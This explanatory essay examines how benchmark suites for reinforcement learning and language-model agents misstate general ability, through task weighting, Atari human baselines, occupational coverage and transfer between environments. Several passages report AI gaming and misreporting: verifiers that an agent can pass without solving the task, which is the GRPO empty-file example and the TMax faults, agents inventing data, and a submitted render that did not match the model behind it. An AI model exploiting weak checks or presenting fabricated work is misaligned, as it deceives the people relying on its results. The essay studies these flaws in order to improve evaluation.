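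The choice of tasks matters most, because any problem outside the suite has a weight of zero. Equal weights favour whichever type of task the suite has most of. In the 22-task version of Jumanji, equal weights give routing tasks 50 per cent of the total, logic tasks 27 per cent and packing tasks 23 per cent. The reference scores used to scale the results also matter. If a task's upper reference score is too low, the scaled scores on that task are large and can dominate the average. Jordan and colleagues average over several reference algorithms, because a single one could unintentionally favour one of the algorithms being compared.

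The mean and median differ especially widely on Atari games, where researchers usually set random play to 0 and a human reference score to 100 per cent, with no upper limit. An agent that scores 50 per cent on 56 games and 10,000 per cent on one more has a mean of about 225 per cent, although the human did better on all but one game. The median limits the effect of one very high score, but it can also hide very low ones. With 57 games, it is the 29th-highest score, so an agent can score zero on 28 games and still have a median above 100 per cent. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) uses the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results and so leaves out the worst quarter as well as the best. Jordan and colleagues prefer the ordinary mean when an algorithm has to work reliably on every problem, because it includes the worst results, although very good results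 elsewhere can still offset them.

### A ranking that reverses twice

Suppose algorithm P scores 0.9 on routing, 0.9 on packing and 0.3 on delayed control, where actions take effect only after some time. Algorithm Q scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. With equal weights, the leader depends on which tasks are in the suite:

| Tasks in the suite | P | Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, packing | 0.90 | 0.70 | P |
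| Routing, packing, delayed control | 0.70 | 0.73 | Q |
| Routing, a near-copy of routing, packing, delayed control | 0.75 | 0.725 | P |

If delayed control has weight q, P's average is 0.9 − 0.6q and Q's is 0.7 + 0.1q, so P leads when q is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Adding the near-copy changes the winner only because it reduces delayed control's weight from 33 per cent in the three-task suite to 25 per cent in the four-task suite.

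The choice of average and reference scores can also change the result. In the three-task suite, P has a median of 0.9 and Q a median of 0.7, so reporting the median would completely hide P's weakness on delayed control. Doubling the distance between the two reference scores for delayed control would halve the scores on that task, to 0.15 for P and 0.4 for Q. P would then also lead on the mean, by 0.65 to 0.60.

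*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which adding a near-copy of one task reverses the ranking of three agents. The agents average 86, 85 and 84 on the original three tasks, but 84, 85 and 88 once the suite also includes a minor variant of the third task.

Real suites contain such near-copies. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) compared the scores of many algorithms across Atari games and found the strongest correlation between Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, two maze games with very similar rules and different graphics. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) avoided close variants when selecting 20 games for a new benchmark, leaving out Ms. Pac-Man, for example, because it included Pac-Man.

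### How far a score extends beyond the suite

Suppose a suite represents a share w of the target problems, and an algorithm has a mean score s on that share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call its unknown mean on the remaining problems u. The mean over all target problems is then

ws + (1 − w)u

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall mean lies between ws and ws + (1 − w). For w = 0.4 and s = 0.9, the mean lies between 0.36 and 0.96.

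The width of this range is 1 − w, here 0.6, whatever the score. More seeds or more instances of the same tasks would make s more precise but would not narrow the range. The calculation also holds only if the tasks faithfully represent their share of the problems, which is not guaranteed, as the heating network in Darmstadt shows. The value of w depends on whether one counts problems by their number, by the money involved or in some other way.

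Comparisons between algorithms are even less certain. If a suite covers a share w of the target problems and P leads Q by d on those, P's lead over all target problems lies between wd − (1 − w) and wd + (1 − w). With w = 0.4 and d = 0.2, P could be anywhere from 0.52 behind to 0.68 ahead. P is certain to lead overall only if w is greater than 1/(1 + d), so the suite must cover more than 83 per cent of the target problems when d is 0.2, and more than 95 per cent when d is 0.05.

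These are worst cases, and the range can be narrowed with evidence that scores on covered and uncovered problems are correlated. Getting that evidence requires running several algorithms on both the suite and a sample of the problems it leaves out. Suppose that earlier algorithms with about 0.9 on the suite all averaged between 0.6 and 0.9 on the other problems. If the new algorithm behaves like them, its overall mean is between 0.72 and 0.90. The sample should include more than the problems that are easiest to simulate, and a new kind of algorithm may not follow the pattern, as happened with MBPO when researchers moved it from one simulated hopping robot to another.

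### Predicting 57 games from five

Aitchison and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence within the Atari suite. They collected published results for 62 algorithms, each tested on at least 40 of the 57 standard games, and searched for the set of five games that best predicted an algorithm's median score over the full suite. The best set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert, and its predictions were typically within about 10 per cent of the true median.

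One run of the algorithm Rainbow on all 57 games takes an estimated 13,680 GPU hours, so a run on five games would take 1,200. Which games are chosen matters more than how many. Predicting the median score from the seven games in the first paper on DQN gives an error of about 39 per cent, while predicting it from the single game Name This Game gives an error of about 27 per cent.

They also tested the five-game set on a later paper whose results they had not used. The estimates for that paper's four algorithms were 13 to 26 per cent too low. Because the errors were similar, the estimates kept the algorithms in the right order except for one pair. C51 and IQN had medians of 109 and 129 per cent, but their estimates were 96 and 95 per cent.

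The predictions are worst for games that require a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need hundreds of actions to reach its first reward. Skiing, which gives its whole reward at the end of a run, is another exception. Algorithms that score higher on Alien, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and River Raid tend to score lower on Skiing, with correlations of about −0.5.

Aitchison and colleagues also prove that no score from a subset can reflect every improvement. If two algorithms differ only on one game outside the subset, they get the same score even though one is better. The same argument applies to the full suite, which is itself a small subset of the problems people might want to solve.

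The method for choosing five games worked only because other researchers had already run dozens of algorithms on most of the 57 games. Nobody has comparable results for a broad set of industrial problems, so nobody can calculate which five tasks would best predict the rest.

### Superhuman scores on Atari

The best-known claims based on such averages are that algorithms play Atari games better than humans. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the 2013 version of DQN beat an expert human on Breakout, Enduro and Pong but was far below human performance on Seaquest, Q*bert and Space Invaders. Later algorithms raised the averages, often by scoring more than ten times the human reference on some games, even though they learned almost nothing on others.

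Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the standard human reference on all 57 games. Agent57 learns a family of policies, some of which explore a great deal while others mostly use what the agent already knows. A separate learning process chooses among them as training proceeds, so the agent can explore more in games that need it. The comparison with an earlier algorithm, MuZero, shows how little of this progress an average can capture:

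| | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Median over the full suite | 2,041% | 1,975% |
| Median estimated from five games | 2,091% | 1,817% |
| Games above the human reference | 51 | 57 |

MuZero leads on both medians even though it scored below the human reference on six games. Badia and colleagues could work on those failures because the suite included the difficult games and researchers published separate scores for them.

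The human reference is also much lower than what people can achieve. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, collected the world records for 58 games. On the usual scale, where the human reference is 100 per cent, the median record is about 4,400 per cent. Rainbow's published scores had a median of about 200 per cent, which seems superhuman. When the world records are set as 100 per cent instead, the same scores have a median of 4.2 per cent, and Rainbow beats the record on two games.

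One objection is that people set these records over several hours, while researchers often stop an agent's game after 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues tested this by retraining Rainbow under stricter rules. Removing the time limit raised its median score only from 2.6 to 2.8 per cent of the records. Rainbow is weaker than Agent57, but *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), published after Agent57's release, argued that agents were still far from superhuman when judged by world records.

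A record is a demanding standard because it is the best result of anyone who has seriously tried. An agent can outscore most players and still fall far short of it. "Superhuman" is therefore too vague to describe these results unless the researcher states which human score they used for comparison.

### Weights from a game between agents and tasks

Balduzzi and colleagues objected to weighting Atari games equally. They proposed Nash averaging, which takes the weights from a two-player game. One player chooses a mix of agents to raise the score, and the other chooses a mix of tasks to lower it. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own mix, and each task's share of the task mix becomes its weight.

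For P and Q, the equilibrium gives delayed control a weight of 2/7 and divides the remaining 5/7 equally between routing and packing. Both algorithms then score 0.729. Adding a copy of routing splits the 5/7 among three tasks and leaves both scores unchanged. But each algorithm also scores the same on packing as on routing, so the method treats these two tasks as copies of each other, although a firm that has to solve both would treat them as different tasks.

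Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers concluded that programs had appeared better than humans because the suite contains many games that suit programs and fewer that test specifically human skills.

The tie is partly a product of the method, because every agent with a positive share in the equilibrium gets the same score. The result does show that under some weighting of the 54 games, no program did better than the human. Such a weighting exists for any player who is best on even one game, since all the weight could go on that game. The result is more persuasive than that because the weights came from a general procedure and were not chosen to make the human win. The study is from 2018, so it doesn't cover Agent57.

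*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises Nash averaging because the final ranking may depend on only a few tasks, even when many results are available. The method also has no way to give important tasks more weight. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

Weights of this kind also make the results less precise. When Jordan and colleagues used them with 100 seeds, the confidence intervals had an average width of 0.183, compared with 0.150 for equal weights. Matching the precision of equal weights would therefore take about 50% more runs.

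Some other methods replace the average with a vote. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ranking of the agents on each game can count as one ballot. Scores then don't need to be normalised, because only the order matters. P would win by two votes to one on the three original tasks, and by three to one with the near-copy of routing added, however large Q's lead on delayed control. Neither voting nor Nash averaging can give any weight to a task that nobody has run.

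### Easier games that defeat trained agents

A suite can also leave out tasks within a single game, because researchers normally test an agent on the same version it trained on. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves up and down with the ball, so an agent can learn to judge the ball's height from the opponent's position. An agent that does this will score well in the ordinary game, but it cannot use the shortcut in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, even though that version should be no harder.

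In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues created more than 200 such variations. In one, a chicken has to cross a road where the cars no longer move. In another, the shields in Space Invaders are a few pixels further to the right. They tested several kinds of trained agent on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every kind performed significantly worse than on the original versions.

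About 130 people also played 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. Average human scores rose on 13 games, fell slightly on Bank Heist and fell more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

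Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variations because most agents did worse on them and the researchers expected people to cope. The human study shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are among all possible changes. The people may also have improved partly through practice. An agent's score can also drop a lot and still be high. For example, IMPALA's average score over the wider set of variations remained above the expert-human reference.

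A test from October 2026 covers a more varied set of changes. Delfosse and colleagues rewrote more than 45 Atari games in JAX, which lets them change rules that are hard to alter in the original programs, such as the positions of ladders. They trained PPO on 15 of the games and tested it without further training on altered versions. They measured the change in performance as

PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|

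where S is the agent's score and R the score of random play, in the modified and the original game. An agent that is 20 points better than random play in the original and 5 points better in the altered version has a PC of −0.75. For most of the changes PC was negative, even when the altered game was easier.

These agents trained for only 10 million steps, with three seeds, and all used the same algorithm. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some modifications change the goal or the best strategy. For instance, if a bonus becomes a penalty, an agent that keeps collecting it is following the rules it learned. A lower score is better evidence of a shortcut when the change affects only colours or removes a danger.

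Some agents do transfer what they learn to new tasks. *Odysseus* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, on five levels of Super Mario Land. The model showed signs of improvement on the game's other five levels and on the 32 levels of a different game, Super Mario Bros. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes between changes of map, mode and game, because success with one kind of change does not guarantee success with another.

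An average can also hide how many agents it describes. Fu and colleagues compared general vision-language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with PPO agents that had each trained on a single game. The PPO agents came first on 14 of the 16 games where they were available. But a row labelled "reinforcement learning" in such a comparison combines the scores of 16 different agents, while each language model plays every game from written instructions. Newer language models are now available and may do better. Even if they don't, the result would show that training an agent on one game works well for that game, not that the agent is generally capable.

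### Methods that worked outside their suite

A defender of broad suites could reply that they only have to identify methods worth trying in industry, not represent it, and that some methods that scored well on them have worked elsewhere. A 2022 paper by Mandhane and colleagues, cited in *SpeedrunBench* (2026), applies MuZero, one of the strongest Atari algorithms, to rate control in video compression, which means deciding how many bits to use for each part of a video. SAC, which became popular through its results on simulated robots, also beat the best rules in Silvestri and colleagues' trial in a real building.

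These cases show that methods that do well on games or simulated robots can be useful for quite different problems. They don't show how often this happens, because successful applications are more likely to become known. PPO, also a standard choice on benchmarks, did worse than the existing rules in Darmstadt. To find out whether a suite is useful for selecting methods, researchers would have to try both high-ranked and low-ranked methods on the same practical problems. If three of ten high-ranked methods worked and so did three of ten low-ranked ones, the ranking would have been no help.

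Suites are easier to defend as a source of ideas. Agent57's improvements in exploration came from studying games on which earlier agents had failed, and a narrower suite might not have included those games. This is a reason to keep difficult and unusual tasks in a suite and to publish the score on each one.

### Wording that fits the result

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by describing the result itself:

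| Result | Wording it supports | Wording that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| P averages 0.90 and Q 0.70 on routing and packing | P scored higher than Q on these two tasks | P is the better general-purpose algorithm |
| Q averages 0.73 and P 0.70 after delayed control is added | Q has a slightly higher average with equal weights; P is better at routing and packing, and Q at delayed control | Q is the better algorithm |
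| A mean of 0.9 on tasks that represent 40 per cent of the target problems | The mean over all target problems is between 0.36 and 0.96 | The algorithm will average about 0.9 in practice |
| Agent57 beats the human reference on 57 games | With the same settings throughout, Agent57 beat the standard human reference on every game in the suite | Agent57 plays Atari better than any human |
| PPO does worse on most altered games | These agents did not transfer well to most of the changes tested | Reinforcement learning cannot produce agents that transfer |

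A paper that publishes the score for each task also lets readers apply their own weights. If a firm's work consists only of these three kinds of problem and the scores carry over to it, the firm should choose P when delayed control is less than 2/7 of the work, and Q when it is more.

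## Which kinds of work the benchmarks for language-model agents cover

Nobody has a complete list of industrial control problems, so nobody can calculate what share of them a suite represents. For language-model agents, which work on a computer by writing commands and reading the results, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their duties comes closer to a complete list. Researchers have compared this catalogue with the tasks in current benchmarks.

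### Commands, files and automatic checks

Suppose a haulage firm wants an agent to find yesterday's late deliveries. The environment is a sandbox, an isolated computer that contains a file of orders. The instruction asks for a new file listing every order that arrived after its deadline. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, describe tasks of this kind as Markov decision processes, like the delivery round:

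| Part | Delivery round | Software environment |
|---|---|---|
| State | customers, orders, van position and load | the instruction, plus every command so far and its output |
| Action | the number of the next stop | one turn of text, with the agent's reasoning and usually a command |
| Reward | minus the distance, after each leg | 1 at the end if the result passes every check, otherwise 0 |

A program called the verifier does the checking. Here it might work out the late orders itself and compare them with the agent's file.

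In GRPO, a common training method, the agent attempts the same task several times, for example eight. Each attempt receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. If the verifier checks only that a file exists, a file containing an empty list earns the full reward, and the agent learns the wrong thing.

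### Mapping 43 benchmarks to US occupations

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. They included a benchmark if agents act in an interactive environment and at least some of its tasks resemble real work. The subjects include programming, web shopping, office software and science, and two of the benchmarks cover robotics. They compared the benchmarks with all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

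From O\*NET they built two trees of categories. The domain tree has 23 job families, such as "Legal", which branch into occupations and then into concrete duties. The skill tree has 41 work activities, such as "getting information", under four broad headings. Neither tree uses any information from the benchmarks, so existing benchmarks could not influence the categories. The comparison then took three steps:

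1. *Sample the tasks.* Many benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks. The team drew tasks in batches of five until new batches added little coverage, and ended up with 10,288 tasks, or 14 per cent of the total.
2. *Map them.* The language model GPT-5 received each task's instruction and the list of categories, and named every domain and skill involved. It gave a valid domain for 91.2 per cent of the tasks and a valid skill for 95.5 per cent.
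3. *Compare the totals.* The team set the number of examples in each domain against the number of people who work in it and their total pay.

People also checked the mapping, but the paper gives two different accounts of this check. According to the main text, two annotators checked 90 examples, and agreement was 90.9 per cent for domains and 89.3 per cent for skills. According to an appendix, three graduate students checked 20 examples from each benchmark, and agreement was 92 and 93 per cent. The students judged GPT-5's answers instead of choosing categories themselves, which tends to produce higher agreement. Errors of this size could not create the large imbalances in the results, though they could change the figures for small domains.

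Computing and mathematics, mostly in the form of programming, dominates the examples but accounts for only 7.6 per cent of US employment. Wang and colleagues contrast it with three domains where much of the work is digital but benchmark examples are rare:

| Domain | Digital share of the work | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
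| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The 7.6 per cent figure exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because it is a share of total employment, which includes builders and nurses, whose work a software agent mostly cannot do. Computing's share of digital work must be larger. But this does not explain the small numbers for management and law.

The digital shares are also rough, because a language model labelled each duty either "digital" or "physical", with no option for conversation. The 88 per cent may therefore include a lot of work that involves a computer only incidentally, such as a manager's talk with an unhappy employee.

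The benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, and hardly test interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs. The paper gives the two skills' combined share of employment as less than 5 per cent, although its own figures for them, 3.1 and 2.4 per cent, add up to 5.5 per cent.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to researchers' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and whose results are easy to check. Fast simulators similarly led researchers towards problems with compact rules. However, the study covers only published benchmarks, and AI companies may train on a different mix of environments.

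### One example is enough to count as coverage

According to the same study, the benchmarks together cover 56.5 per cent of the domain tree and 85.4 per cent of the skill tree, which correspond to 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 skills. A category counts as covered if GPT-5 assigned even one task to it.

Law therefore counts as much as computing, although it has only 0.3 per cent of the examples. If a family needed at least 1 per cent of the examples to count as covered, two families, law, and architecture and engineering, would drop out, leaving at most 11 of 23 (48 per cent). The families are also broad, with an average of 32 occupations each among the 743 in O\*NET that involve computer use. A single bookkeeping task is enough for accountants, budget analysts and everyone else in business and finance to count as covered.

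Among individual benchmarks, too, more tasks do not necessarily mean more kinds of work. The team's nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, cover five job families, while SWE-bench's 2,294 programming tasks cover three. However, about two tasks per family would provide very little evidence of how well an agent does in any of them.

The figure for skills is higher partly because the skills are so general. A programmer who reads an error message and a lawyer who looks for a precedent both count as "getting information". About a third of the tasks involve four or more skills, so a few programming tasks can cover many categories without testing any of those skills in a law firm.

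Neither percentage can therefore serve as the share of target problems in the formula for how far a score extends beyond a suite.

### Large numbers of tasks and few usable ones

Three benchmarks, ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop, contain 49,104 of the 72,342 tasks, or 68 per cent. Wang and colleagues put each benchmark's sample in random order 500 times to test how quickly new tasks stopped adding new categories. For WebShop, the test stopped after an average of 14 of the 300 sampled tasks, which already included about 90 per cent of the job families in the sample. Most of the full benchmark's 12,251 tasks add no new kind of work, just as extra delivery rounds from one instance generator add none.

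Some tasks do not measure what they are supposed to. Yao and colleagues examined 14,399 environments from TMax, a public collection for training agents that work in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. They used GPT-5.4 to check the instruction, set-up files and verifier of each environment for faults, and it classed 35.8 per cent as clean. The most common fault it found, in 40.4 per cent, was a verifier that an agent could satisfy without solving the task. One task asks for a C program that watches a folder using specified methods, but the verifier checks only for a running program with the right name and output. In another, the agent is supposed to piece together an incident from a video, a program and network traffic, but a file with the complete answer is on the same computer.

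GPT-5.4 then attempted the clean tasks, and the team removed those it failed twice. About 3,500 environments remained, roughly a quarter of the original set. Some of these may still be faulty. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 120 of the original environments without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed with 94 of the 105 "faulty" verdicts but only 6 of the 15 "clean" ones.

Yao and colleagues removed faulty and unsolved environments, not duplicates, and the remaining ones still covered all eight of their skill groups. The filtering is therefore strong evidence that the number of environments overstates the amount of usable material, but only indirect evidence that this number overstates variety. The filtering may even have reduced variety, since the tasks GPT-5.4 could not solve may have included unusual ones.

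Filtering made the collection smaller but better for training. The team trained models of four sizes on the filtered environments and compared them with published results for the same models trained on the full collection. On two terminal benchmarks, the gains from reinforcement learning were on average 106 and 30 per cent larger with the filtered set.

Developers who want more variety often look for near-duplicates. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents may learn surface patterns if their environments are too similar, and describes systems that remove tasks with similar descriptions by comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. This method is less likely to catch tasks that are described differently but need practically the same program, such as "find the late deliveries" and "find the overdue library books".

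### Nine files or 775

Even a task from an underrepresented occupation can leave out much of the job. In many benchmarks, the expert who writes a task also chooses the files that come with it, so the agent never has to search through everything an employee would have. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured how much choosing the files in advance raises scores.

One benchmark reconstructs a pharmaceutical company from records that a real company donated, with identifying details removed. Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on events in the company's history, such as auditing a change of supplier. In each run, the agent received either all the files that an employee in the relevant role could see or only those that one of the experts had chosen for the task. The full set had 775 files for some roles, while the experts' selections had a median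 of nine.

Three agents completed 192 runs, and each task had several pass-or-fail criteria, 72 in all:

| | Everything the employee can see | Files chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed, all agents | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% |
| Agent read the necessary evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed when it had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |

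The last two rows explain the difference. Agents that found the evidence did about equally well in both conditions, but agents found it less often when given the full set of files. In the other condition, the experts had already done part of the job by choosing the files.

The simplification didn't change the ranking of the three agents, so it was harmless for choosing among them, but it shrank Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 from 14.2 points to 7.7. Replacing one expert's files with the other's for the same task changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the best and worst agents in the full environment.

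The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only eight tasks, all from one company. The 95 per cent interval for the 8.7-point difference runs from 1.0 to 15.6, and in one task the agents did worse with the experts' files. The experts could only select existing files, so benchmark developers who rewrite or summarise the material may make a task even easier.

### Economic value, workers' wishes and freelance projects

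The imbalance that Wang and colleagues found has led some developers to start from the work itself and not from what is easy to check. Three benchmarks do this in different ways:

| Benchmark | How its developers choose tasks | What the score means | Best score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | economically valuable work, written up by experts in each occupation | share of results that are as good as an expert's or better | 83.0% (GPT-5.4) |
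| JobBench | duties that workers say they would like to hand over | weighted share of grading items passed | 45.9% (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | real freelance projects | share of projects where the result is at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

All three scores predate the models of autumn 2026, so current models probably do better.

GDPval has the widest coverage of the 43 benchmarks in the occupational mapping. Its 220 tasks cover 11 job families and 24 skills. In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a score of 83.0 per cent on GDPval and criticise the benchmark for giving the agent a tidy packet of source material. For example, one GDPval task for reporters is to edit an article from such a packet. In a survey of more than 1,500 workers, however, reporters most wanted to delegate checking facts against different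 sources.

Li and colleagues used this survey to choose 35 occupations and write 130 tasks for JobBench. Each grading item is a chain of yes-or-no criteria, and the agent earns nothing for the item unless it meets all of them, which makes high scores harder to reach. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9 per cent on the harder half of JobBench, less than half its GDPval score. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap does not show that the model is half as good at the work people want to delegate.

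JobBench's developers ran several agents on each candidate task and kept the task only if, between them, the agents passed more than 90 per cent of its grading items. This is a sensible way to remove faulty items, but it also excludes duties that no current agent can handle, even if workers would very much like to hand them over.

The Remote Labor Index, developed by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, takes its tasks from the freelance market. Epoch AI lists 240 projects in 23 domains, including architecture, animation and game development. According to Scale AI, a typical project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the result.

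The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects when the benchmark appeared. Less than a year later, the best agent completed 15.8 per cent, or about 38 of the 240. The newer models also had better software around them, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work, so not all of the improvement comes from the models. These figures are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also explains why the judges are still human. An automatic judge, adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models, gave GPT-5.5 17.9 per cent, while people gave it 6.3. The automatic judge ranked the models almost correctly but greatly overestimated the newest ones.

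Freelance projects make good tests because they come with a brief, a price and a finished product. Much of a manager's work lacks all three. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even high scores on benchmarks like GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not mean that agents could take over whole digital professions, because the benchmarks' tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

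### Untested work and failed work

Low coverage of a domain is not evidence that agents perform poorly in it. Because only 0.3 per cent of the examples are in law, the benchmarks show very little about whether agents do legal work well or badly. Tests with a single question and answer, which the mapping excluded, add some information.

Wang and colleagues also estimated how autonomous agents are in each domain, but a low estimate can reflect a lack of long tasks rather than a limit in the agents. They broke recorded attempts into small steps, counted the steps in each task, and defined autonomy as the largest number of steps at which agents still succeed often enough, for example 80 per cent of the time. Outside computing, business and office work, most domains have few or no tasks with more than six steps. An agent that succeeded at every task in such a domain would have a measured autonomy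 of about six, the same as an agent that fails at tasks with seven steps.

Agents do not always score well in the fields that benchmarks cover most. In software engineering, which has many benchmark tasks, success rates fell sharply as tasks became longer. In JobBench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.2 per cent in computing and mathematics, below its overall score of 45.9 per cent, and 64.2 per cent in arts and design. Some of these differences may come from how hard the tasks in each group are, since the harder half of the benchmark has only 65 tasks.

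A table of results should leave untested domains blank. Entering zero would count missing evidence as failure, and averaging only the tested domains would mean assuming that the untested ones are similar.

### Whether programming skill carries over

Wang and colleagues accept that programming ability could speed up other kinds of work, but say that general programming tasks miss much of what is specific to each field. The lack of benchmarks for other work may therefore matter even if, as a defender of the focus on programming could argue, an agent that can program can do many other jobs by writing programs.

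There is good evidence that agents use programming in this way. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) recorded 48 people and four agent systems on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents wrote programs for practically everything, even design tasks, which people did with visual tools. They were at least 88 per cent faster than people, but their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to fill gaps. Newer models are much better than these 2025 ones, but similar problems still appeared in July 2026, when GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom from an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that did not match it.

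In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for agents too. The Center for AI Safety did not find this pattern on the Remote Labor Index, where agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. The agents could not yet transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished some long coding projects in minutes. Forecasts for other work based on programming results could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

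### Training in one environment and testing in another

A more direct test is to train an agent in one environment and try it in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, did this with five environments: a web shop, question answering with a search engine, crafting items in a Minecraft-like game, household tasks described in text, and a grid world. The table shows their results for a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model:

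| Trained in | Score there, before and after | Average change in the other four | Worst change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | 28.6 → 86.5 | +4.8 | −2.4 |
| Search | 31.2 → 46.1 | +5.9 | −9.8 |
| Crafting | 33.6 → 80.9 | +6.7 | +1.0 |
| Household | 26.6 → 92.0 | +3.1 | −1.6 |
| Grid world | 67.0 → 88.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 |

On average, training raised the score by 41 points in the environment where the model trained and by 3.4 points in the others. For a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, the average gains were 51 and 3.3 points. Transfer between environments was small and unreliable, and training in the grid world cut the score in the web shop by almost two thirds.

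Harder tasks were much less of an obstacle than new environments. Training only on the easier web-shop tasks raised the larger model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Xi and colleagues link the weak transfer between environments to differences in background knowledge and in what the agent sees and can do. An agent trained in a web shop can use what it learned to make more difficult purchases there, but it has learned little about searching a house.

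Yao and colleagues found much broader transfer among terminal tasks. They divided the filtered environments into eight domains, such as debugging, security and data processing, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on all of them or on a selection. They then tested every version on about 300 new tasks from all eight domains:

| Domains in training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| none (before reinforcement learning) | 32.3% |
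| 2 | 49.2% |
| 4 | 53.6% |
| 6 | 55.2% |
| 8 | 53.9% |

Training on just two domains, debugging and systems, produced most of the improvement. The success rate in data processing, which was not one of the two, rose from 29.2 to 47.7 per cent, compared with 56.9 per cent after training on all eight domains. Training on more than four domains made no clear difference, since one percentage point is only about three tasks. The two-domain version also trained on only about 800 environments, so its lower score may reflect fewer tasks as well as a narrower range.

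Yao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly teaches general habits, such as looking around before acting and not repeating a failed command, while the model already has the specific skills from earlier training. One of their experiments supports the claim about earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, they trained models on two sets of about 13,600 recorded examples, one narrow and one varied. The models did about equally well at first, but after reinforcement learning the one trained on varied examples was clearly ahead.

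The two studies are compatible, because all of Yao's domains use the same terminal and the same kinds of command, whereas Xi's environments differ in both. Together they suggest that programming skill carries over fairly well to other work an agent can do by typing commands, but much less reliably to work with a different interface. They do not show whether training with more kinds of interface would help with one the agent has never seen. Xi and colleagues trained models in several environments, together or one after another, and report consistently strong results overall with little forgetting, but those results come from environments that were part of the training.

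An experiment to test whether training in more kinds of environment helps agents in new ones would keep the number of training tasks fixed, spread them over one, five or twenty kinds of environment, and test the agents in other kinds with unfamiliar interfaces. It would also need larger models, because the models in these comparisons have 8 billion parameters or fewer and may transfer what they learn less well than the models companies use.
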